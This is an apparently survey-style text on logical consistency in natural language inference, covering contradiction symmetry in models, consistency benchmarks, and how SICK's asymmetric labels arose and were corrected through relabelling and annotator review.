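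The loss is also zero if the model always gives contradiction the same tiny probability. Li and colleagues acknowledge that, without labelled examples, their consistency losses can push every verdict towards neutral. They therefore kept the usual loss for matching reference labels and added the consistency losses with adjustable weights. These were the results when they used all the labelled training data:

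| Training | Global rate for symmetry | Conditional rate for symmetry | Accuracy on SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 19.3% | 59.7% | 90.3% |
| Adding mirrored pairs | 6.2% | 28.1% | 90.3% |
| Adding random caption pairs too | 1.4% | 26.8% | 90.5% |
| Adding caption triples too | 1.1% | 25.5% | 90.2% |

The global rate fell much further than the conditional rate because the model returned contradiction far less often. In the run with full counts, the number of pairs with a contradiction verdict in at least one order fell from 26,803 to 5,327. At the old conditional rate, this drop alone would have reduced violations from 16,091 to about 3,200. The conditional rate also fell, which brought violations down to 1,302.

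Under one of the chain rules, A must contradict C if A entails B and B contradicts C. After training, the global violation rate for this rule fell from 1.8% to 0.2%, almost entirely because the model rarely predicted both that A entailed B and that B contradicted C. When it did predict both, it still failed to predict that A contradicted C in 46.5% of cases, almost as often as before.

Li and colleagues expected more neutral verdicts for random captions, and these may well be right, but no labels exist to confirm it. The unchanged accuracy on SNLI isn't strong evidence either, because NLI test sets contain similar numbers of each label, while most random pairs of sentences are probably unrelated. The researchers also make this point, noting that the SNLI and MultiNLI test sets have only about 7,000 neutral pairs between them.

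The training also produced a model that was more consistent but less accurate than another. With only 1% of the labelled data and all the consistency losses, it scored 80.6% on SNLI, ten points below the model trained on all the labels without those losses. But it violated symmetry much less often, at rates of 7.8% globally and 34.0% conditionally.

Wang and colleagues tried the simpler method of swapping the premise and hypothesis in some of the neutral and contradictory training pairs. This hardly affected InferSent, but when they swapped all such pairs, a model called ESIM dropped from 57% to 38% on a test with misleading word overlap. This was probably because they left the entailment pairs in their original order. The original premise then came first only in entailment pairs, so a model that could tell premises from hypotheses by their style could learn that clue instead of the meaning.

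### Sentences about mathematics

De Paiva and colleagues tested larger language models on sentences from the abstracts of a category theory journal. Three members of the team each wrote an entailed, a neutral and a contradictory hypothesis for 31 sentences, which made 279 pairs, 93 of them contradictory. The symmetry test used the contradictory pairs and produced 49 mismatches.

The paper's calculation of the total, 5 times 93, suggests that five models took this test. It lists ten in two groups of five and doesn't say which group it used:

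- GPT-4, Llama 2, Llama 3, Claude 3 and Mistral Large
- Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2 72B, Mixtral 8x22B, DeepSeek 67B and Gemma 2 27B

Llama 2 recognised only 61% of the contradictions in their original order, while the other four models in its group each recognised at least 95%. If Llama 2 was tested for symmetry, it may account for many of the 49 failures.

The models recognised at least 90% of the contradictions on average in each group, so nearly all the tested pairs probably received at least one contradiction verdict, and the global and conditional rates should be close. The conditional violation rate is therefore between about 10% and 12%, whether the total was 465 or 495. This is far below BERT's 60%, but BERT was tested on random captions, and these models on pairs that mathematicians wrote to conflict. The models also answered each question only once, so noise and misread replies may explain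 some of the failures.

They also tested self-entailment by giving models the same sentence as premise and hypothesis. The models failed in 3 of 2,312 cases (0.13%). In one failure, the model's explanation was that the pair was neutral because the two sentences were identical and conveyed the same information. The people who labelled SNLI did much worse, giving the wrong label to 42 of the 309 identical pairs in Monteiro's count.

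As a control, De Paiva and colleagues tested whether models used the premise at all by replacing every premise with "Right adjoints preserve limits", which has no bearing on the hypotheses. Four models then correctly returned neutral for between 96% and 100% of the pairs. A model that relied on clues in the hypothesis would have kept returning contradiction for hypotheses with negative wording. This control is useful before any symmetry test, because swapping the premise and hypothesis moves such clues into the premise.

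In the same study, GPT-4 wrote hypotheses for each of the three labels and later judged them. It classified 12 of the 29 hypotheses (41%) that it had written to be neutral as entailments, which is a reason not to let a model write and label the test items without supervision.

### Splitting a hypothesis into smaller claims

Splitting the hypothesis is another way to make several questions from one pair. *NLI under the Microscope* uses a small Llama model to break the hypotheses of 1,000 SNLI pairs into single claims. For example, "Two men cut grass by hand" yields the claims that there are two people, that they are men, and that they are cutting grass by hand. The judge first decides whether the hypothesis entails each claim, and the test discards any claim the judge rejects. The judge then compares the premise with each remaining claim, and the test checks those verdicts against the verdict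 on the whole hypothesis.

The six models in the test matched the reference labels for 82% to 90% of the pairs, and their verdicts were consistent for 74% to 88%. GPT-4o mini was the most accurate, at 89.8%, but its consistency was 84.0%, while GPT-4o was the most consistent, at 87.9%, with an accuracy of 88.5%. Some of the inconsistencies may not be real, because one of the test's rules is invalid. Under that rule, a premise that contradicts a whole hypothesis must also contradict at least one of its parts, but a premise can contradict the whole without contradicting any single part.

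Inconsistent verdicts were more likely to disagree with the reference label. Based on the published rates, GPT-4o mini's overall verdict did so in about 26% of the inconsistent cases and 7% of the consistent ones. For the larger Llama 3 model, the figures were 42% and 7%. Failing this check is therefore a useful warning, although most of the flagged verdicts still matched the label.

Another method is to ask only about the small claims and combine the verdicts by rule. The whole is an entailment if the premise entails every claim, a contradiction if the premise contradicts any claim, and neutral otherwise. This makes the result consistent by construction, but Srikanth and Rudinger found that it lowered accuracy for all six models. GPT-4o mini's accuracy, for example, fell from 89.8% to 81.3%.

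*Atomic-SNLI* (2026) found that the method's accuracy fell from 91% for hypotheses with one fact to 77% for those with two. When the model judged the whole sentence instead, it scored 88% on hypotheses with two facts. Entailments suffered most, because one wrong verdict on a part makes the combined verdict wrong. With two facts, the combined verdicts identified only 49% of the true entailments. Independent errors alone would have lowered accuracy to about 82%, so the claims in longer hypotheses must also have been harder to judge, or the splitting must have introduced errors.

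### Scoring whole sets of answers

Newer benchmarks often group related questions into sets and score each set as a whole. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* introduces ConsistencyBench, which has 1,904 questions in 493 sets. One test checks whether a model that accepts "if P, then Q" also accepts "if not Q, then not P". The best of 18 models, GPT-4.1, answered 83.0% of individual questions correctly but was consistent on only 46.7% of the sets.

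*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) presents CRTBench, which has 350 families of five questions each. One family begins with the rule that if it is raining, the ground is wet. The other versions rephrase the rule or the question, for instance by asking "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?" A family counts as consistent only if the model answers all five versions correctly.

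| Benchmark | Model | Single questions correct | Sets passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConsistencyBench | GPT-4.1 | 83.0% | 46.7% |
| CRTBench | GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| CRTBench | GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| CRTBench | o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

For CRTBench, the single-question figures cover only the original version of each question, and the GPT-5.4 models ran without extra reasoning.

Set scores are lower than scores on single questions largely because a model must answer every question in a set correctly. ConsistencyBench has an average of 3.9 questions per set. If each answer had an independent 83% chance of being right, a set of that size would be fully correct about 49% of the time, which is close to the observed 46.7%. Similarly, GPT-5.4-mini passed 72%, 85%, 95% and 99% of the four most common types of rewording in CRTBench. Multiplying these rates gives 57%, and it passed 60%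 of the families. The set scores therefore add little information beyond the error rates on the separate questions. The breakdown by type is more informative because it shows that GPT-5.4-mini struggled most with negation and reversed conditionals.

CRTBench's score also measures accuracy because it depends on the reference answers, and this affected GPT-5.4's results. High reasoning effort raised the model's score on nested negations from 50% to 94%, but lowered its score on questions about "all" and "some" from 92% to 20%. It replied "Cannot be determined" to 119 of those 250 questions, and the benchmark counted every such reply as wrong. Gu and Chen attribute this to excessive caution, but some of the replies may be defensible if the questions infer "some" from "all". In modern logic, "all unicorns are white" doesn't imply that some unicorn is white, because there may be no unicorns. Gu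 and Chen checked the reference answers themselves and did not measure agreement between independent annotators.

Another kind of benchmark uses a logic program to test whether a set of answers can all be true. For *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) wrote 390 case files, such as a set of facts and rules for scheduling meetings, and asked models roughly five related questions at a time. A model answers entailed, contradicted or unknown. The researchers turn "entailed" into a formula stating that the claim is true and "contradicted" into one stating that it is false. The program then checks whether these formulas and the facts of the case can all be true. Five models answered 74% to 80% of the questions correctly, but their answers passed the check in only 46% to 56% of the sets.

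This measure also mixes accuracy with consistency. The formulas include the facts of the case, so one answer that conflicts with those facts makes the whole set fail, even if it agrees with every other answer. An answer of "unknown" adds no formula, so a model that always gave that answer would pass every set.

Salla and colleagues also used the program to improve the answers. When a new answer conflicted with earlier ones, the program identified the conflict and the model tried again. For DeepSeek-R1, this raised the share of sets that passed from 56% to 94% and accuracy from 80% to 85%. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. Another table gives the same model an initial accuracy of 68% and a set score of 62%. In that table, a simpler method, which replaces a conflicting answer with "unknown", raised the set score to 92% but the share of "unknown"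 answers only from 18% to 19%. Repairing 30% of the sets would require at least one new "unknown" in each, which would raise that share by about six percentage points.

Some benchmarks test whether models can find inconsistencies in a given text, which is a different skill from keeping their own verdicts consistent. Song, Son and Lee (2025), in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, built Set-SNLI by turning SNLI pairs into small sets of sentences. They illustrate the difficulty with three statements, any two of which can be true together, but not all three: a train arrives at 8 or at 9, it does not arrive at 8, and it does not arrive at 9.

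A judge that compares sentences two at a time should therefore miss some contradictions. OpenAI's o3-mini had a macro-averaged F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of 0.655 when it compared pairs and 0.919 when it read the whole set. A small network that Song and colleagues trained for the task scored 0.981, but only 0.432 after they trained it on a different dataset of questions and answers. It had apparently learned the patterns of one dataset rather than a general test for consistency.

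*LogiConBench* (2026) reports that leading models now exceed 95% on existing sets of this kind, and introduces a harder task in which a model receives two to five statements and must list every combination of true and false that avoids a contradiction. GPT-5, the best of 14 models, produced a perfect list in 34% of cases on average, even with worked examples. However, it answered correctly about 92% of the time when given a single combination and asked whether it was contradictory.

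Here too, small errors add up. Four statements have 16 combinations. If a model had an independent 93% chance of judging each one correctly, it would get the full list right 31% of the time, and GPT-5 scored 30%. The calculation also works for three statements, but it is too high for two and too low for five. It predicts 75% for two statements, where GPT-5 scored 41%, and 3% for five, where it scored 16%. Listing the combinations must therefore involve difficulties, and perhaps shortcuts, that judging them one at a time does not.

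### A related symmetry in newer models

The results for contradiction symmetry above all come from older or smaller models. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) more recently tested a similar rule, that if Amy is in front of Bob, then Bob is behind Amy. They gave models a shuffled list of such statements about a line of people and asked whether the person at one end was in front of the person at the other. They then used this rule to rewrite some of the statements, shuffled the list again, and asked the same question.

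For lines of 4 to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to the original and rewritten questions in 79% of cases without extra reasoning and in 99% with high reasoning effort. With 2,048 people, agreement at high effort fell to 67%. The model answered 94% of the original questions correctly but 65% of the rewritten ones. The 2,048-person test also changed how the statements were presented, so length may not be the only cause of the drop.

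GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original questions also fell from 93% to 71% when "left" and "right" replaced "in front of" and "behind", although the underlying problems were the same. With the new wording, it answered yes to 78% of the questions, when yes was correct for half of them. A judge that passes a symmetry check in one vocabulary may therefore fail it in another.

GPT-5-mini's results illustrate why the swap test of Wang and colleagues could hide violations. The model answered 70% of the original questions and 72% of the rewritten ones correctly, but in 33% of the pairs it got exactly one of the two right. The overall scores were close because it missed only the original question about as often as it missed only the rewritten one.

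High agreement can also mislead. In the test with 2,048 people, GPT-5.4's answers agreed with each other in 82.5% of cases at low reasoning effort and 67% at high effort. But at low effort it answered only 65% of the original questions and 53% of the rewritten ones correctly, not much better than guessing. Jiang and Zhai therefore subtract the agreement expected from a model that gave independent answers with the same overall share of yes answers. On this corrected scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, low effort scored 0.05 and high effort 0.21.

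## Why do reference labels call a pair contradictory in only one direction?

The two directions of a sentence pair can get conflicting labels when different people judge each direction without being told whether both sentences describe the same person or event. This happened with SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge), a dataset of nearly 10,000 English sentence pairs with a separate label for each direction.

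### Building SICK

Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues (2014), in *SemEval-2014 Task 1*, describe how they made SICK to test whether language systems can work out the meaning of a whole sentence from its words. They started with captions of 750 photographs and 750 pairs of video descriptions, and turned them into sentence pairs in three steps:

1. Simplify each sentence by removing names, dates and similar difficulties.
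2. Write up to three variations: one with a similar meaning, one that contradicts the sentence or contrasts strongly with it, and one that uses most of the same words to mean something else. For a sentence about a turtle following a fish, one variation made the fish red, another denied that the turtle was following it, and the third had the fish follow the turtle.
3. Combine the sentences into pairs, and add some pairs of unrelated sentences.

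Ten crowd workers then judged each pair. Five saw the sentences in one order and five in the other, and each group's majority vote became the label for that direction. No worker judged the same pair in both orders, so none could notice a mismatch.

### How often the labels are asymmetric

In *Correcting Contradictions*, Kalouli, Real and de Paiva (2017) found 611 asymmetric labels among the 9,840 pairs they examined. A later paper by the same team, *WordNet for "Easy" Textual Inferences*, reports that 1,424 pairs were labelled contradictory in both directions.

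| Label from A to B | Label from B to A | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Contradiction | 1,424 |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 327 |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 276 |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 8 |

Kalouli and colleagues describe the 611 pairs as about 6% of the dataset. This is a global violation rate, and it is low mainly because most pairs in SICK are neutral or entailments in both directions and so cannot break the rule. The conditional rate counts only the pairs labelled contradictory in at least one direction:

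611 / (1,424 + 611) = 611 / 2,035 ≈ 30%

About 18% of SICK's contradiction labels have no matching label in the other direction. The small model that Blanck and colleagues trained on SNLI changed its label for about 20% of contradictory pairs when the sentences were swapped. The comparison is loose because the datasets differ, but it doesn't suggest that human majority votes are much more consistent than a small model.

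The asymmetries are easy to miss because SICK also gives each pair a single overall label, and none of the 611 asymmetric pairs has the overall label contradiction. Marelli and colleagues report 1,424 pairs with that label, which is exactly the number of two-way contradictions. They also report 5,595 neutral pairs, which equals the 4,992 that are neutral in both directions plus the 603 that are neutral in one direction and contradictory in the other. The remaining eight asymmetric pairs have the overall label entailment.

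The overall label therefore seems to require a contradiction in both directions. But the paper defines a contradiction as a pair in which B is false whenever A is true, which concerns only the direction from A to B. By that definition, 327 of the neutral pairs are contradictions according to the annotators' votes.

### The same boy or two different boys

Most of the asymmetric labels involve indefinite articles. In one pair, A is "A fearful little boy is on a climbing wall" and B is "A fearful little boy is on the ground". The sentences can't both be true if they describe the same boy at the same moment, but they can if they describe two boys. "A boy" usually introduces somebody new each time, which favours two boys and a neutral label.

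The annotators had no instructions on this point. *Textual Inference* (Kalouli, Real and de Paiva, 2017) reports that they also didn't know the sentences came from captions, and had only an example of each label to guide them. Of 108 asymmetric pairs inspected for that paper, the researchers attributed 81 to unclear reference. In *Correcting Contradictions*, they attribute the trouble with 520 of the 611 pairs to flaws in the dataset's design, chiefly unclear reference. They warn that they can't give exact counts for each cause because many pairs have more than one problem.

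Unclear reference can't produce an asymmetry by itself. Swapping the sentences about the boy leaves both indefinite articles in place, so a reader should answer neutral in both orders if they imagine two boys, and contradiction in both if they imagine one. The labels conflict only because the two groups of five happened to settle on different readings.

A simple calculation shows how easily this can happen. Suppose that each annotator independently has a probability p of choosing contradiction, whatever the order of the sentences. The probability q that at least three of five choose it is:

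q = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The probability that exactly one of the two groups reaches this majority is 2q(1 − q). The labels are asymmetric for 43% of such pairs if p is 0.6, and still for 11% if p is 0.8. This asymmetry can arise even if every annotator is careful and consistent and the order of the sentences has no effect. If chance is the main cause, the two common types of asymmetry should be about equally frequent, and the counts of 327 and 276 are fairly close.

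Annotators also seem to have resolved the ambiguity differently for different kinds of sentences. *NeuralLog* (Chen, Gao and Moss, 2021) compares two pairs with the same structure. The overall label is neutral for "A man is folding a tortilla" and "A man is unfolding a tortilla", but contradiction for "A man is playing a guitar" and "A man is not playing a guitar". Either label would be reasonable for either pair, depending on whether both sentences are about the same man. Perhaps the word "not" encourages people to read the second sentence as denying the first, and therefore as being about the same man.

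However, the word doesn't determine the labels. In another pair, an Asian woman in a crowd is carrying a black bag in one sentence and not carrying one in the other, yet the annotators still labelled the pair contradictory in one direction and neutral in the other.

### Faulty sentences and plain mistakes

Kalouli and colleagues describe three other causes:

- **Ungrammatical sentences.** One example is "The black and white dog isn't running and there is no person standing behind". A reader might add "it" at the end or delete "behind", and the two corrections can lead to different labels.
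- **Nonsensical sentences.** "A motorcycle is riding standing up on the seat of the vehicle" has probably lost the word "rider".
- **Plain mistakes.** In one pair, "The blond girl" is dancing behind the sound equipment in A and in front of it in B. The annotators decided that A contradicts B but that B is neutral to A. The definite article makes it clear that this is one girl, so the label should be contradiction in both directions. The researchers suggest that some annotators may have imagined two observers standing in different places.

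The eight pairs in which A entails B and B contradicts A are the hardest to defend, because the two labels can't both be right if A could be true. In one pair, a woman cracks an egg into a bowl in A and into a dish in B. A bowl is a kind of dish, which explains the entailment. But people also use "dish" for something flat, in contrast to a bowl, which may explain the contradiction. The order could matter because reading "dish" first may bring the flat kind to mind.

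In another of the eight, a man is aiming a gun in A and drawing it in B. The annotators apparently reasoned that he must have drawn the gun before aiming it. That reasoning supports an entailment only if B can refer to an earlier moment, while a contradiction requires both sentences to describe the same moment.

### Repairing the labels with the coreference assumption

A symmetric label for the two sentences about the boy could be either neutral or contradiction, so the researchers needed a convention. Bowman and colleagues had already illustrated the difficulty using the sentences "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean". These are contradictory if they describe the same event and neutral if they may describe different ones. If annotators never assume a shared event, almost all contradictions will involve sweeping statements. If they always assume one, even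 unrelated sentences count as contradictory, such as one about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the US Supreme Court and one about somebody's lunch.

Kalouli and colleagues considered taking the indefinite articles literally. A contradiction would then usually need a sentence that rules out every case, such as "There is no man chopping a log with an axe", paired with a sentence about a man who is doing so. Nearly all the other asymmetric pairs would become neutral, and more than half of the pairs in the dataset were neutral already. The researchers also considered replacing "a" with "the", but decided that this would turn SICK into a different dataset.

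They instead assumed coreference, meaning that both sentences describe the same people, objects and event, whatever articles the sentences use. "A man is getting off the car" then contradicts "A man is getting into a car". They applied this assumption with two restrictions.

The first restriction is that each sentence must contain only one predicate, meaning one action or state together with its participants. Their example of a pair that violates it is "There is no man singing and playing the guitar" and "A man is playing a guitar". They treat the pair as neutral, because a man may be playing without singing.

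The second restriction is that the sentences must be close in meaning. "A large green ball is missing a potato" and "A large green ball is hitting a potato" are close enough to count as a contradiction. "A man is eating a banana" and "The man is not eating a banana by a tree" are not, because the first sentence doesn't mention a tree. Kalouli and colleagues admit that closeness is hard to define and may vary between annotators. To reduce the variation, they began by correcting the same pairs together.

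The second restriction has a clear purpose, since it keeps unrelated sentences, such as those about Ginsburg and lunch, from being labeled contradictions. The need for the first is less obvious. The pair about singing and playing would be neutral even without it, because both sentences can be true of a man who plays without singing. The restriction can also hide real contradictions. "The man is singing and playing the guitar" and "The man is not playing the guitar" can't both be true of the same man at the same moment, but the method would not label them a contradiction because the first sentence has two predicates.

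Any convention that gives both directions the same label makes the dataset symmetric, so the symmetry of the repaired labels is not evidence that the researchers chose the right convention.

### A second team checks the corrections

The same researchers also corrected other parts of SICK. In *Textual Inference*, they checked the 1,513 pairs labelled as A entailing B and B being neutral to A, and judged 178 of the labels wrong. For the paper on WordNet, a database of English word meanings, they wrote rules for pairs that differ by no more than one word. The rules assigned labels to 1,651 pairs, and 336 of these labels differed from SICK's. In one corrected pair, a woman is "combing" her hair in the first sentence and "arranging" it in the second. SICK had labelled the pair neutral in both directions, but combing is a way of arranging hair, so the first sentence entails the second.

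In *MonaLog*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2019) wanted to test their inference program on the corrected labels. Together, the two sets of corrections covered 3,016 pairs and changed 409 labels. Of these, 190 changed from neutral to contradiction and 198 from entailment to neutral. Two members of the team labelled all 409 pairs again and agreed with the earlier correction on only 246 (60%). They settled the other cases by discussion.

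*Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies* (Kalouli, Hu and colleagues, 2022), a later paper by members of both teams, reports problems with roughly 100 of about 400 corrections. The lower figure may be what remained after the discussion. Either way, specialists in logic and language had made these corrections to short sentences about everyday scenes, and other specialists still questioned about a quarter of them. A corrected label is therefore better treated as a second opinion than as the truth. The 409 changes came from the work on entailments and one-word differences, so they don't measure how good the corrections to the 611 asymmetric pairs are.

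### Labelling the whole dataset again

For *Curing the SICK*, the researchers reviewed all 9,927 pairs in the full release of SICK. To reduce the work, they first ran five versions of four symbolic inference systems, which are programs that apply explicit rules of logic and word meaning. These programs return entailment or contradiction only when they find a proof, and most of them fall back on neutral when they find none. The researchers therefore set a stricter condition for accepting a neutral label:

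| Result from the five programs | Pairs | Accepted because SICK's label agreed | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three returned the same label, entailment or contradiction | 2,579 | 2,537 | 42 |
| All five returned neutral | 5,344 | 4,274 | 1,070 |
| Any other result | 2,004 | 0 | 2,004 |

These figures leave 3,116 pairs for people to label, although the paper gives the number as 3,138.

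The condition for neutral pairs is weak, because a unanimous neutral verdict from the five programs is poor evidence that a pair is neutral. All five returned neutral for 351 pairs that SICK had labelled contradictory. The researchers then examined those pairs by hand, and they rejected only 52 of SICK's contradiction labels in the whole manual stage. They therefore judged at least 299 of the 351 pairs to be contradictions, which all five programs had missed.

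This matters for the asymmetric pairs because nearly all of them are labelled neutral overall. In one example from the WordNet paper, children in red shirts are playing in the leaves in A and sleeping in the leaves in B. The annotators labelled A neutral to B, but decided that B contradicts A. WordNet doesn't list "play" and "sleep" as opposites, so programs that depend on it may well find no contradiction. If all five missed it, the researchers would have accepted the neutral label without looking at the pair.

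The manual work took two years. Five of the researchers first labelled 345 pairs, discussed every disagreement and drew up guidelines on 15 kinds of problem. Three of them then labelled each remaining pair independently, and the majority decided. They flagged ungrammatical and absurd pairs without giving them a label, and ignored differences of tense. For coreference, the final guidelines include these rules:

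- If the action is the same and the subjects are opposites, the pair is a contradiction, as with "A woman is walking" and "A man is walking".
- If only an object is shared, the pair is neutral, as with a dog eating a bone and a cat playing with a bone.
- If nothing is shared, the pair is neutral, as with a man walking and a dog eating.

Some of these choices are debatable. A man and a woman can walk at the same time, so the first rule works only if the two sentences describe a single walker. The researchers' initial guidelines made "A woman is walking" and "A woman is dancing" neutral, because a person may walk during a dance, but the final guidelines make the pair a contradiction. Both labels are symmetric, so we can't use logic to choose between them.

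The researchers allowed separate labels for strict logic and for common sense. By strict logic, the manual stage produced these results:

| Original label | Kept | Changed to entailment | Changed to contradiction | Changed to neutral | Flagged as ungrammatical or absurd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 1,009 | – | 36 | 241 | 43 |
| Contradiction | 426 | 5 | – | 34 | 13 |
| Neutral | 527 | 49 | 699 | – | 56 |

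In total, 1,176 pairs lost their original label, including the 112 flagged pairs. The paper reports this as around 9% of the dataset, but its own counts give 11.8%. The researchers accepted 4,274 neutral pairs automatically without examining them, so they would probably have changed more labels if they had checked every pair.

More than half of the changes were from neutral to contradiction. The asymmetric pairs probably account for many of these, since 603 of them had the overall label neutral and the new guidelines assume coreference wherever it is plausible. The paper doesn't report how many of the changed pairs were asymmetric. Of the 478 contradiction labels that people reviewed, only 34 became neutral. SICK's overall label therefore missed many contradictions but rarely marked a pair as contradictory without good reason.

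### Datasets with a label for only one direction

Researchers can't use the SNLI and MultiNLI labels to detect asymmetries of this kind, because annotators labeled each pair in only one direction. A tenth of SNLI's pairs received extra votes, but those were also for the original direction, and the other pairs have only the writer's label. To test whether SNLI's contradictions are symmetric, a researcher would have to swap the sentences and have people label them again.

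SNLI's contradictions may well be more symmetric than SICK's. To reduce the problem of unclear reference, Bowman and colleagues told their workers that both sentences described one photograph. Given the caption "A dog is lying in the grass", a worker could assume that the dog was the most prominent thing in the picture and write a false sentence about that same dog. They say this greatly reduces the problem without completely solving it. SICK's 30% is therefore a poor estimate for SNLI, and SNLI's published labels can't be used to calculate a better one.

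MultiNLI is even harder to assess. Kalouli and colleagues note that its annotators were similarly told to decide whether one sentence was definitely true or definitely false given the other. But MultiNLI covers many kinds of writing besides captions, so its annotators often had no single scene that both sentences had to refer to.

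## When annotators disagree, is the label wrong or the sentence unclear?

Annotators who give a sentence pair different labels may all be right, because the sentences may have a second reasonable reading or the instructions may have left out a convention that decides the label. It is also possible that one of the annotators made a mistake.

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng et al., 2024) contains a clear example of a slip. The premise is that some people made little effort to convert the inhabitants of Asia to Christianity, despite the Jesuits' presence there, and the hypothesis is that the Jesuits' presence helped to convert them. One annotator labelled this pair both a contradiction and an entailment, and explained the entailment by writing that both sentences suggest the speaker does not understand. Neither sentence mentions a speaker, so the explanation probably belonged to another pair.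 The annotator later rejected the explanation.

The sentence pair "A person is folding a sheet" and "A person is folding a piece of paper" has two reasonable readings. Kalouli and colleagues point out that the pair is an entailment if the sheet is paper and a contradiction if it is bed linen. A reader who doesn't assume either meaning would choose neutral.

In one SICK pair, a man, a woman and two girls are walking on a beach in one sentence and sitting on it in the other. The correct label depends on a convention that was left unstated. The sentences are contradictory if they describe the same moment, and neutral if the group could have sat down later. The original label was neutral, and Kalouli and colleagues changed it to contradiction. Many of SICK's asymmetric labels arose in a similar way.

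Researchers can correct a label that an annotator got wrong by mistake. If annotators disagree because no one stated a labeling convention, researchers can state one and collect new labels. But an ambiguous sentence has no single correct label until someone rewrites it or chooses one reading.

Ambiguity also makes a failed consistency check weaker evidence of a logical error. Suppose a judge takes "sheet" to mean bed linen when it sees two sentences in one order and paper when they are swapped, and returns contradiction and then entailment. Under any single reading, at least one verdict is wrong. But each is right under the reading the judge used, so the judge has changed its interpretation without making an error of logic.

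### A hundred labels for each item

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, tested how well a few votes represent wider opinion. They collected 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items and released them as ChaosNLI. For SNLI and MultiNLI, they chose pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. They also relabelled every development item in αNLI, a related task in which people choose the more likely of two explanations for how a story unfolded. Each of those items originally had one label.

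| Source | Items relabelled | Majority label changed | Changes as a share of the full development set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 1,514 | 24.97% | 3.78% |
| MultiNLI | 1,599 | 31.77% | 5.08% |
| αNLI | 1,532 | 10.64% | 10.64% |

Later papers sometimes quote these results loosely. Kalouli and colleagues write that 100 annotators would change the majority label for 30% of SNLI's examples. The correct figure is 25%, and it applies only to pairs that had divided the original annotators. The ChaosNLI paper's own introduction instead gives 20%. The shares of the full SNLI and MultiNLI sets whose majority label would change are much lower, but they are minimums because Nie and colleagues did not relabel pairs on which four or five annotators had agreed.

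With only five votes per item, many majorities would change with more votes, even if every annotator were careful. Suppose that only two labels are plausible and that, before the vote, every split of support between them is equally likely. The losing label then has a 34% chance of being the more popular one in the population after a three-to-two vote, and an 11% chance after a four-to-one vote. The observed rates of change for SNLI and MultiNLI are slightly below 34%.

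For some pairs, the new votes gave a clear answer. In one SNLI pair, the premise is that a woman is sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators chose entailment, but 93 of the new 100 chose neutral. On other pairs, annotators remained divided. When the premise described a person gliding with a huge parachute and the hypothesis described the person "falling to safety" with it, 50 of the new annotators chose entailment and 50 chose neutral.

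The seven votes for entailment in the headphones example may be mistakes. Nie and colleagues screened their workers with easy items that had nearly unanimous answers, and mixed more of these into the work. Workers who passed the screening still averaged about 92% on the easy items. Errors at that rate could explain a minority of a few per cent, but not an even split.

Even 100 labels per item do not always produce a stable majority. Nie and colleagues asked a separate group of annotators for another 100 labels on each of 200 SNLI items and 200 MultiNLI items. The two groups' majority labels matched for 94% of the SNLI items but only 86% of the MultiNLI items.

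ChaosNLI's SNLI and MultiNLI items are unusually contentious, so they don't show how common real disagreement is. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, give a better estimate because they did not select pairs for disagreement. They took 496 pairs from five datasets and asked 50 people to rate each one on a sliding scale from definitely false to definitely true, which left an average of 39 ratings per pair after filtering. They then fitted two models to the ratings, one with a single cluster and one that allowed several, and tested both on held-out ratings. About 20% of the pairs had a substantial second cluster.

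In a separate experiment, annotators disagreed more when they had more context. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 when the premise was a full paragraph. Longer texts are more tiring to judge, which may explain part of the increase.

### Asking annotators to review their own labels

Vote counts alone can't separate slips from reasonable readings. Weber-Genzel and colleagues therefore collected reasons as well as labels for 500 of ChaosNLI's MultiNLI pairs:

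1. Four annotators with training in computational linguistics labelled every pair. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each.
2. At least a month later, the same four people saw all 1,933 explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. This produced 7,732 judgments.
3. The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had proposed it now rejected their own explanation.

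The four annotators had proposed 878 different labels for the 500 pairs, and 129 of these were errors by this definition:

| Label | Proposed in the first round | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 263 | 53 | 20% |
| Neutral | 403 | 23 | 6% |
| Contradiction | 212 | 53 | 25% |

The remaining 749 labels still average 1.5 per pair, so most of the disagreement survived the review. But the review removed a quarter of the contradiction labels, and testers rely on contradiction labels to choose pairs for a symmetry check. The share removed would probably be lower across MultiNLI as a whole, because earlier annotators had disagreed on all 500 of these pairs.

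The paper also describes 188 of the 500 pairs (37.6%) as self-identified errors. This can't be the number of pairs with an erroneous label, because there were only 129 such labels. It probably counts pairs where an annotator withdrew at least one explanation, even if another still supported the same label.

Agreement between the annotators (where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers removed the explanations that their own writers had rejected. It rose to 0.69 when they instead kept only explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. Some of this rise is automatic, since removing labels that other people reject usually increases agreement.

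The result also depends on who decides what counts as an error. In one pair, the premise is that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for each preprint, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator labeled this a contradiction and later changed their mind, but two of the others accepted the annotator's explanation for the label. The label is therefore an error only if the annotator's own later judgment counts over theirs. Annotators may also withdraw a reasonable label because someone else persuades them, or defend a bad one out of stubbornness.

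### Why neutral attracts the most disagreement

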